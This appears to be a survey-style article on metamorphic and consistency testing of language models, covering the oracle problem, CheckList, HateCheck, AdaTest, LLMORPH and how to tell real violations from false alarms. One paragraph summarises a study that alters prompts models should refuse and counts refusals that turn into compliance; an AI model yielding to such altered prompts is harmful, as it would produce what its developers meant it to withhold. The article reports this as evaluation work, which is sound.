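# Consistency and metamorphic testing of language model reasoning

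## Testing answers when there is no answer key

Consistency testing is a way to find errors in a language model without knowing the right answers in advance. The tester asks several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be correct. If a model answers yes to both "Is this contract valid?" and "Is this contract invalid?", at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing whether the contract is valid. Software engineers developed the method, called metamorphic testing, in the 1990s for ordinary programs, and researchers have since applied it to language model reasoning. It is a black-box check, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

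### The oracle problem

Most tests of language models use a fixed set of questions and an answer key, and the score is the share of answers that match the key. Software engineers call such a key an oracle, their term for anything that can establish whether a single answer is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting an oracle. The paper quotes Elaine Weyuker on programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which no one would need to write if the answer were already known.

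*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to a language model for a summary or advice has many acceptable answers. A logic puzzle has a single right answer, but somebody has to work it out for each puzzle. A forecast has no answer key until the outcome is known. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that even when a key exists, a model may have memorised the answers because published questions leak into training data, and a test that permits only two or three answers rewards lucky guesses.

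Consistency checks can also test systems that outperform every available judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used chess engines as an example because anyone can see who won a game, but no person can reliably grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who should win, so the evaluation shouldn't change either. They gave Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, 200,000 such positions along with rotated and mirrored copies. In 0.6% of cases, or about 1,200 positions, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A beginner could recognise these differences as errors without being able to tell which evaluation was wrong.

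### From sines to syllogisms

The textbook example of the method is a program that computes sines. Suppose it returns 0.2079 for sin 12°. A tester cannot tell whether that is right without a reference table. But the sine curve is symmetric about 90°, so sin(x) = sin(180° − x) for every x. The tester therefore runs the program on 168°. If it returns 0.2079 again, the two outputs agree. If it returns 0.3090, the difference is too large to be rounding error, so the program is wrong at 12°, at 168° or at both.

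Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They thought it wasteful that testers usually do nothing further with a test that exposes no error. They proposed assuming that the program still contains errors and building new tests from the ones it seemed to pass. One of their examples is a faulty binary search, a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, the program correctly returns position 6. The neighbours 18 and 40 must then be in positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither when the tester searches for them, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half.

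Another of their programs solves systems of linear equations. It returns a correct solution to three equations, so substituting the solution back into them reveals no error. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that no solution exists.

Programmers were using mathematical identities to check numerical software before the 1998 report. According to *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), the report extended the idea from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities, which allows it to be used beyond arithmetic.

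In its general form, a metamorphic relation is an "if–then" rule over at least two inputs. Write f(x) for the output that the system gives on input x. The rule is then:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If relation R holds among the inputs, relation S must hold among the outputs. For a program that computes sines, R could be "the two angles add up to 180°" and S "the two outputs are equal". The rule has to be true of the correct outputs, so it must come from geometry or logic rather than from the program under test.

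When the system is a language model, the inputs are questions. The tester starts with a source question and derives one or more follow-up questions from it so that R holds. The source question and its follow-ups form a question family. The tester asks the model every question in the family and checks whether the answers satisfy S. A violation is a set of answers that fails S even though the questions satisfy R.

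Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a syllogism. The source question states that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, then asks whether it follows that Tweety can fly. For the follow-up question, the tester replaces the first premise with its contrapositive. The contrapositive of "if P then Q" is "if not Q then not P", so the new premise is "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Both versions rule out exactly the same thing, a bird that cannot fly, so whatever follows from one follows from the other.

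| Part of the test | Sine program | Syllogism |
|---|---|---|
| Source question | What is sin 12°? | All birds can fly. Tweety is a bird. Does it follow that Tweety can fly? |
| Follow-up question | What is sin 168°? | Anything that cannot fly is not a bird. Tweety is a bird. Does it follow that Tweety can fly? |
| Relation R among the inputs | The angles add up to 180° | One premise becomes its contrapositive |
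| Relation S among the outputs | Equal numbers | Same verdict |
| Example of a violation | 0.2079 and 0.3090 | "Yes" and "No" |

Penguins don't matter here, because the question is only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Any reader can see that the right answer is yes both times, so an oracle is available, but the check doesn't use it. A tester who rewrites one premise in a thirty-premise argument may not know whether the conclusion follows, but does know that the two verdicts must match.

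### Three kinds of relation among answers

The simplest relation S is invariance, which requires the follow-up to get the same answer as the source. The sine, the rotated chessboard and the syllogism are all examples, and so is any rewording that preserves a question's meaning.

Other follow-ups should change the answer in a way the tester can predict. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) build a family of questions around the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining". A model should answer yes when asked whether the ground is wet and no when asked whether it is *not* wet. Models may also answer "Cannot be determined", and that answer must stay the same when the question is negated, since premises that don't settle whether the ground is wet don't settle whether it is not wet either.

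When outputs are numbers, testers can often predict only an inequality between them. Segura and colleagues describe a check on a search engine in which adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. "Metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the engine passed. Fluri and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasts. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. An inequality is a weak test because many implausible answers can satisfy it. In this example, any second figure from 50% to 100% passes.

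Finally, a relation can constrain several answers jointly even when no single answer determines another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. Either figure might be reasonable alone, but together they exceed 100%. Yes-or-no answers can conflict in the same way. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether Ann is taller than Ben and whether Ben is taller than Cat, but no when asked whether Ann is taller than Cat. Any two of these answers are compatible, so the tester has to check all three together to find the contradiction.

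Mixing these relations makes a test harder to pass by accident. A model that answers yes to everything passes every same-answer check on yes-or-no questions, but it fails as soon as a follow-up question negates the original. Test suites organised by skill, such as CheckList, use both same-answer and known-direction relations.

### Putting the questions to a language model

A sine program returns the same output each time it runs on the same input, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. It generates its answer piece by piece, normally with some randomness in the choice of each piece. Testers can reduce this randomness, but Zheng and colleagues note that some variation may remain even then because of the software and hardware. Many models also write out reasoning steps before they answer. A consistency check can ignore these steps and compare only the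 final answers.

A tester has to account for the conversation in which a question appears, because the model's input is the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If the follow-up comes right after the source question, the model can match its earlier answer without working anything out.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how strongly a model sticks to its first answer when it can still see it. They had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible in the conversation, and 32.5% of the time when the experimenters had overwritten that answer with "xx". It never changed its answer when the first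 one was visible and the advice was either blank or in agreement. A tester who repeated questions in that setting would record perfect consistency, whatever the quality of the answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed a similar bias towards their first choice.

A model's earlier answer can also influence its answers to different questions in the same conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's answer to one question about a subject, such as "Is chess a sport?", at either yes or no, and recorded how the odds of a yes shifted on another question, such as "Is chess physically demanding?". The two conversations differed only in that one word. Across 22 models and 3,600 question pairs, changing the word shifted later answers, and for some pairs an earlier yes made a later yes less likely. Asking related questions in one conversation can therefore hide real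 contradictions, and it can also create contradictions that would not appear if the questions were asked separately.

The remedy is to open a new conversation for every question, as Paleka and colleagues do when they query their forecasters. But this also removes earlier context that the answer may depend on. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with answers to the same message sent alone. It found that 44.7% differed materially, and that the full conversation usually gave the better answer where quality differed. Each question in a family therefore has to include all its own premises, or the tester will be measuring the effect of missing context. A model that is consistent across separate conversations may also behave differently halfway through a long one.

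### Failing and passing

A metamorphic relation is by definition a rule that correct answers obey, so if every answer in a question family is correct, S holds. By contraposition, which was also used to rewrite the premise about birds, if S fails, at least one of the answers is wrong. This argument needs no oracle, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. In the linear-equations example, the source answer was right and the follow-up was wrong, but the reverse was equally possible.

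The proof covers only genuine violations, but a test can also report false alarms, which are violations caused by the test itself. R may fail to hold because the follow-up has changed the meaning of the question, a fault known as semantic drift. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". When "car" is replaced with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. The model correctly changed its answer from "Yes" to "Unknown", but a same-answer check would have reported a violation.

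A test can also fail because the rule is wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of these rules the perennial weakness of metamorphic testing, because people guess them, mine them from data or crowdsource them, and so cannot be sure they are valid. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, accepting that they will find fewer errors so that they can trust the ones they do find.

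If a model answers yes to a question and no to a reworded version, one of the answers is wrong, so the pair counts as a violation even if the difference is due to randomness. To find out whether the rewording caused the change, the tester has to run each version repeatedly.

Passing a test does not prove that a program is correct in the way that failing one proves it is wrong. A program that returns the square of the sine instead of the sine gives 0.0432 for both 12° and 168°, and it satisfies the symmetry rule for every other angle too. Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in program checkers, an earlier method of verifying a program's output, in which rejection means the output is definitely wrong but acceptance does not guarantee that it is right.

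Consistency tests catch guessing easily. A model that answers yes or no at random passes one same-answer pair half the time, and a source question with four such follow-ups one time in sixteen. Systematic misunderstanding is much harder to catch. Suppose a tester tells a model that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that the ground is wet, then asks whether it is raining. The premises don't settle the question, because something else may have wet the ground. A model that reads the rule backwards will answer yes. It will probably answer yes again when the tester replaces the rule with its contrapositive, and no when the tester asks whether it is not raining. All three answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other, so the model passes. How much evidence of correct reasoning a pass provides therefore depends on how often models make consistent errors, which nobody can measure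 without an answer key.

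## Test suites organised by skill: CheckList and its successors

A single metamorphic relation tests one thing, so a model can pass a rewording check on every question and still mishandle the word "not". A tester who never writes a negated question won't find this failure. A test suite organised by skill makes such gaps easier to see. The tester lists the skills a task requires, writes several types of test for each, and reports a failure rate for every test instead of one overall score. The best-known design is CheckList, from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues.

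### How the grid works

CheckList is a grid with skills as rows and types of test as columns. The paper suggests ten skills to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. Testers are expected to add others that their task needs.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions with known answers, all aimed at one skill. It needs an oracle, but providing one takes little effort because the tester writes questions with obvious answers. The other two columns hold metamorphic relations. Invariance tests require the same answer, and directional expectation tests require a predictable change. Neither needs an answer key, so a tester can run both on unlabelled text such as customers' messages.

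A row for negation might look like this:

| | Minimum functionality test | Invariance test | Directional expectation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source question | Everyone who is not a member pays £5. Omar is not a member. Is it true that Omar pays £5? | The same | The same |
| Change | None | "Omar is not a member" becomes "It is not the case that Omar is a member" | The question becomes "Is it true that Omar does not pay £5?" |
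| The model passes if | It answers yes | Its two answers match | Yes becomes no, or no becomes yes |

To fill a cell, the tester turns the example into a template and writes a list of words for each slot. The template might be "Everyone who is not {GROUP} {ACTION}. {NAME} is not {GROUP}. Is it true that {NAME} {ACTION}?" With ten groups, ten actions and twenty names, this makes 2,000 questions. The CheckList software combines the lists and can also suggest words for them using a language model. For example, the model fills the blank in "I really ___ the flight" with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

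Each cell shows the failure rate, which is the number of failed cases divided by the total number of cases. In a minimum functionality test, a case is one question. In the other two test types, it is a source question with its follow-up. A model that gets 300 of the 2,000 questions wrong has a failure rate of 15%.

### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. These were some of the failure rates, in per cent:

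| Example and correct answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "That is a private aircraft." (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

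The usual benchmark gave little sign of these problems. BERT classified 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing negation correctly, and RoBERTa 93.9%.

To tell whether negation is causing a high failure rate in the negation row, a tester also needs the failure rate on similar sentences without negation. BERT and RoBERTa failed nearly every negated neutral sentence, but they also failed most neutral sentences without negation, because their training data had only positive and negative labels. Microsoft's service never failed on the plain neutral sentences but failed on 40.4% of the negated ones, so negation did cause its errors.

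The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa had surpassed human accuracy on the standard benchmark. Yet BERT failed 98% of the tests that paired questions such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", and RoBERTa failed 34.4%. BERT did much better on an invariance test that used real question pairs, where swapping the order of the two questions changed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases. But a model that calls the "before" and "after" questions duplicates in both orders passes the swap test with two wrong answers, so the labelled test is needed to detect this consistent error.

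For reading comprehension, the researchers gave a larger BERT model short passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the pattern was reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. The sentence structure was the same throughout, so the errors came largely from stereotypes about jobs. A single failure rate for negation would have hidden this.

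These models are now about seven years old, and their failure rates are not evidence about current models. All eight negation tests in the paper's results tables are minimum functionality tests, so the best-known evidence for CheckList on negation depends on labelled answers.

### Does the grid help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, they spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. It thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some of its tests were new to the researchers, including tests of hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation such as "I wish it was good". The study had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code,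 so it's unclear how much the grid contributed beyond five hours of concentrated testing.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. Six received no guidance, six received the list of skills, and six received the list and the template tools. The averages per person were:

| | No guidance | Skills only | Skills and templates |
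|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants given the skills and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but another rater's scores gave nearly identical totals.

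Most of the gain came from the list of skills. Adding templates raised the number of bugs found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference too small to interpret with six people in each group. The study also can't show whether invariance and directional tests help, because participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

### Choosing the skills

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the functions to test in *HateCheck*, a suite for hate speech detectors, by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, so the suite tests for this error. The researchers started with 59 candidate functions and kept 29. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful and a test case needs a clear label, so the suite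 does not cover some of the hardest decisions moderators make.

Eighteen of the functions cover hateful posts, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven cover harmless posts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Each of the suite's 3,728 cases has a label, so they are all minimum functionality tests in CheckList's terms.

The paired functions were essential for interpreting the results. Perspective, a Google tool, correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless negated statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die", while a rival product, SiftNinja, correctly classified 96.2%. But SiftNinja labelled almost everything harmless and detected only 2.9% of the hateful statements containing a negation, so its high score on the harmless ones was not evidence that it could handle negation.

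Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness". The functions tested may also not suit another setting. For example, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Letting a model propose the tests

Writing tests by hand is slow, and people tend to repeat the same sentence patterns. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person selects them. The person starts with a few tests on one topic, and GPT-3 writes many more like them. The software runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how badly that model does. The person reads the top few, discards those with a wrong expected answer, and sorts the rest into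 subtopics. The accepted tests then go into GPT-3's next prompt.

Each round can bring the tests closer to a failure. One participant testing Microsoft's sentiment service began with "This is not good", which the service correctly gave no chance of being positive. After several rounds, the participant reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service wrongly rated 94% likely to be positive.

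Ten specialists tried AdaTest and CheckList for eight minutes per task, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed tests by hand. They always did the manual session first, so practice may explain part of the difference, although Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

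AdaTest also showed that a test suite can give a low failure rate and still miss many failures. CheckList's tests had given the same Microsoft service failure rates of 4% and 0% on two of the sentiment topics, but participants found many failures in both. For example, the service correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but rated "I really like this place" as neutral. A template can miss this kind of failure because it can produce thousands of sentences without changing the tense of the verb.

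AdaTest cannot give a better estimate of how often a model fails, however. Its tests come from a search for failures, so the share that a model fails depends on how long and how skilfully someone searched.

A person still has to judge whether each test is fair, and some people can judge this better than others. In one study, 24 participants wrote political opinions that a moderation tool should not flag as toxic, some from their own side's perspective and some from the other side's. Reviewers who belonged to the side being represented were half as likely to say they might post an opinion themselves if an outsider had written it.

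### Suites for models that follow prompts

The systems in these studies mostly performed one fixed task, whereas a chat model takes its task from the prompt. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList's skills into MMT4NL, a framework with nine types of test for prompts that may include worked examples. They altered 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes-or-no questions by hand, using a script only to add typos. They then gave both versions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with zero, one or several worked examples. The pass rate is the share of pairs whose answers have the expected relation.

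Some small changes did alter the answers. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the US Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but no when "sclerosis" was misspelled "scleorsis". On the yes-or-no questions, negation had the lowest pass rates, 60–68% for GPT-4o and 60–62% for Gemini when the prompt gave no background information. Background information raised most pass rates above 90%, but negation reached only 78–84% for GPT-4o and 64–74% for Gemini. Worked examples made no clear difference on these questions.

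The negation results may reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the models. In the published example, "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?", and a model passes only if it gives the opposite answer. But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the correct answer is no both times, and a model that gets both right fails. If many of the 50 items resemble this one, a large share of the violations are false alarms. With only 50 items, a pass rate of 66% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so most of the differences between skills could be due to chance.

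A grid can also vary the task the model is given. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, wrote four versions of each school mathematics problem and set four tasks on each: solve it, say whether it gives enough information, judge a finished solution, and find the first wrong step in a faulty one. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 79.5% on solving problems and 28.1% on finding the wrong step. GPT-4o scored 95.0% and 87.8%. Rewording the problems alone would have given little sign of the specialised model's main weakness, because its average across the four tasks was 53.3 on the originals and 51.2 on the reworded versions.

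### How testers build suites in 2026

Some suites for current models are short lists of tasks with fixed answers. *GardenBench* (2026) has 102 tests in 11 groups, including ciphers, puzzles and public transport, and is cheap enough to run every day. It contains only what CheckList calls minimum functionality tests. Easy questions are still informative because models that score highly on expert questions can fail trivial ones, as *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) notes.

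*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the choice of skills as well as the writing of tests. It tests language models that grade other models' writing. A fixed list of tests works badly here because the expected effect of a change depends on what the grader measures. For example, adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. In SANE, an AI agent reads a description of what the grader should measure, lists the skills this requires, and writes changes to the text along with their expected effects on the score.

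Across five kinds of grader, the agent produced 108 distinct types of test that suited the grader's purpose, while an existing tool with a fixed library had seven. Language models validated the agent's 133 candidate test families, and only 77 (57.9%) passed. A comparison with human labels gives some evidence that the surviving tests measure something real, but it covered only one of the five kinds of grader. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed the tests for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, against 0.10 for the fixed library.

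A third approach takes the rows from the safety claims that developers publish about their models. For each claim, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, find prompts that the model should refuse, alter them, and check whether it still refuses. They ran 1,836 altered prompts on two models, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a refusal had turned into compliance. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these, so the reported number of failures would have been about 16 times as high without human review.

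### What the grid leaves out

Programmers can measure how much of a program their tests exercise by counting the lines of code that run. A tester who sees only a language model's answers cannot do this, and no complete list of reasoning skills exists to use instead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes its list of ten capabilities as a bookkeeping device that is neither exhaustive nor a claim about how models work inside. A tester can therefore fill every cell of the grid and still miss skills they did not think to list.

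Coverage is easier to define when a task has written rules, which reasoning in general does not. *AdaT²* (2026) tests customer-service agents for airlines, shops, telecoms companies and banks. It counts how many of the explicit boundaries in the rules its tests cover, and records which sides they cover. If a policy allowed refunds within 24 hours, for example, a tester could ask for one after 23 hours and another after 25.

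People also miss variations within the skills they do list. One team in the AdaTest study had already used CheckList to test a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. They had checked that changing a person's name didn't affect the result, but had never replaced the name with "I". AdaTest showed that the model treated "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

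Wording can even determine whether a model seems to have a skill. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) expressed the same negation with a prefix and with the word "not", and found very different accuracy. A negation row that used only one form would give a misleading result for the other.

Finally, models can fail when a question combines skills. *SciTrek* (2025) tested 13 models on questions about long collections of scientific articles, 132 of which involved negation. No model answered more than 19% of the negation questions correctly. On the 94 that also required reasoning about relations between items, no model exceeded 6.4%. A test suite with separate rows for negation and relations, each containing short, simple questions, could miss these failures. Covering every pair of CheckList's ten suggested skills would require 45 additional sets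 of tests.

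## Building paired questions and telling real failures from noise

A violation can have several causes. The change of wording may have led the model into an error, or the model's answers may vary even when the wording stays the same. The violation may also be a false alarm, because the rewording changed the question's meaning or software misread an answer. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to know what can go wrong at each stage of the test.

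### The stages of a test

Zheng and colleagues divide metamorphic testing into four phases: choosing source questions, deriving follow-ups, running the system and checking the relation. Testing a language model usually also requires verifying that each follow-up has the intended meaning and extracting a definite answer from the model's text.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates most of this. In one example, a passage says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks which geological features are formed by glaciers. The prompt tells GPT-4o to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. The tool creates a follow-up by adding random spaces, which shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the source question and "cirque" to the follow-up, so the tool records a violation. "Unknown" is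 right, because the passage says where glaciers form, not what they produce. The final score is the failure rate across all valid question families.

Source questions can come from any suitable text, but some make the test meaningless. Zhou and colleagues used a logic solver to remove puzzles whose premises contradicted each other. Contradictory premises imply every conclusion and its negation, so a model could defend both "true" and "false", and a conflict between its answers would not be evidence of faulty reasoning.

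### Three ways to derive a follow-up

The cheapest way to build paired questions is to use ordinary code to fill in a template or make a fixed edit. Fifteen of LLMORPH's 36 relations work this way, including one that inserts typing errors and one that adds a random sentence at the end. Because the code doesn't take meaning into account, it can cause semantic drift when applied to a sentence the programmer didn't foresee. For instance, the random sentence might be relevant to the question.

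A language model can write more varied and natural follow-ups. The tester gives it a few examples and an instruction such as "paraphrase the following text". The meaning may drift if the model drops a qualification or picks a stronger term. The model can also change the text too much. When Cho and colleagues tested misspellings, "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a person might not understand either.

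By default, LLMORPH uses the model under test to write these follow-ups. This is risky because a model that misinterprets a phrase may repeat the error in its paraphrase and then answer both versions consistently.

The third way is to change a formal statement before putting it into words. Zhou and colleagues start with puzzles already translated into logic. Their software applies a law of logic to one of the formulas, and a language model instructed to translate and not to reason turns the result into English. One law replaces "if P then Q" with "not P, or Q". The premise that all social media applications have chat or video features then becomes the statement that every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features.

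The two formulas are provably equivalent, so drift can enter only in the translation between logic and English. For example, some readers take "either … or" to mean "one but not both". On that reading, the new premise implies that other applications have no chat or video features, which the original did not. Such errors seem to be rare, since an audit attributed only 1.38% of the reported violations to drift or misread answers. But the method works only for questions that someone can express in logic, and it often produces sentences that nobody would naturally write.

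Whichever method the tester uses, a change that is harmless in one task may matter in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't alter the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score.

### Checking that the meaning survived

If only the instructions change, a tester can check a few templates instead of thousands of follow-ups. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) changed only the instructions to test language models as judges of other texts. They asked each judge "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" about the same statement. Their 880 items needed only 20 instruction templates. A program checks that paired templates allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. An earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, had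 a template that reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

When the question itself changes, each follow-up needs its own check. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, automated this with a second model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They ran it in both directions and kept the lower result:

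meaning score = min(P(follow-up follows from source), P(source follows from follow-up))

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a follow-up that leaves something out still follows from the source. "The acting was superb" follows from "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak", but not the other way round. A separate check rejected follow-ups that were much less fluent than their sources.

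The study is called explanation-guided because it chose which word to change by measuring how strongly each word influenced the prediction. The most effective measure masked one word at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed. The study is not a strict black-box check, because this measure requires access to the model's scores and the others require access to its internals. A language model then replaced the chosen word with a weaker one, for example changing "a boring and predictable movie" to "a plain and predictable movie". The systems under test were small models trained to classify film reviews, news stories and software bug reports.

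Verification sharply lowered the failure rates. Deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed the prediction of one model, DistilBERT, in 17.57% of cases, but the edit both changed the prediction and passed the checks in only 1.71%. Across all the models and tasks, weakening a word produced verified failures in 4.27% of cases, compared with 1.48% for deleting one. Targeting the most influential word had a smaller effect. When a language model did the rewriting, the rate was 4.63% with that word as the target and 3.91% with a random target.

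Human reviewers judged that 179 of the 189 follow-ups that passed the meaning check (94.7%) had kept the correct label. But so had 66 of the 108 it rejected, by their judgment, so the check discards many usable tests. The check was also too lenient with crude edits. The two checks together accepted 31.4% of follow-ups made by inserting random words, while reviewers found only 8.6% both fluent and correctly labelled.

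The threshold helps explain this leniency. Chen and Besenk accepted any follow-up with a meaning score above 0.08, a value they chose based on how many failures survived at different thresholds. One of their published examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It scores 0.65 and passes both checks, although the edit could reasonably change a sentiment classifier's output. So the verified failure rates, though much better estimates than the raw ones, still include some false alarms.

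### Extracting and comparing answers

Answers are easiest to extract when the model can give only a few. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so comparing two answers is trivial, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out. Zhou and colleagues required each response to include a labelled field containing one of three verdicts, and logged any response that their software couldn't read.

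Free responses are harder to score. A model may mention several possible answers before settling on one, so a rule that takes the first "yes" or "no" may pick up an answer the model later rejected. If rewording a question changes only how the model arranges its response, this rule can record a change of answer that never happened.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid rules for extracting answers had exaggerated earlier estimates of how sensitive models are to wording. The rules missed valid answers, and accuracy varied considerably from one prompt to another. When a language model graded the responses instead, accuracy varied much less and was higher on average. Carefully designed extraction rules did about as well as the grader.

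Testers also have to decide how to handle responses from which they can't extract an answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from unreadable responses, since a refusal is something the model did and an unreadable response may be caused by a software fault. Dropping both from the results could hide a real effect, for instance if one wording caused many more refusals than the other.

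For free-text answers, LLMORPH uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists align. It treats answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. A pair that scores in between fails whether the relation requires the same answer or a different one. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether two answers agree. "Omar pays £5" and "Omar does not pay £5" contradict each other but share most of their words, while "unknown" and "The passage doesn't say" mean the same thing but share none.

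A tester can use a language model to judge whether two answers agree, but its judgement may also depend on how the request is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that instructions intended to be equivalent produced systematically different judgements. The tester therefore has to test the judge for consistency too, or the judge's errors will count against the model under test.

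### Half a million tests with LLMORPH

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a study by the researchers who built LLMORPH, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and used the tool to run 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. The 561,267 tests covered answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text.

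The average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Failure rates depended far more on the metamorphic relation being tested than on the model. Two relations that only forbade the model from finding a contradiction between certain sentences had failure rates of about 0%. The highest rate, 80%, came from a relation that swapped two things in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and required the opposite relationship as the answer. A failure rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports which relations produced it.

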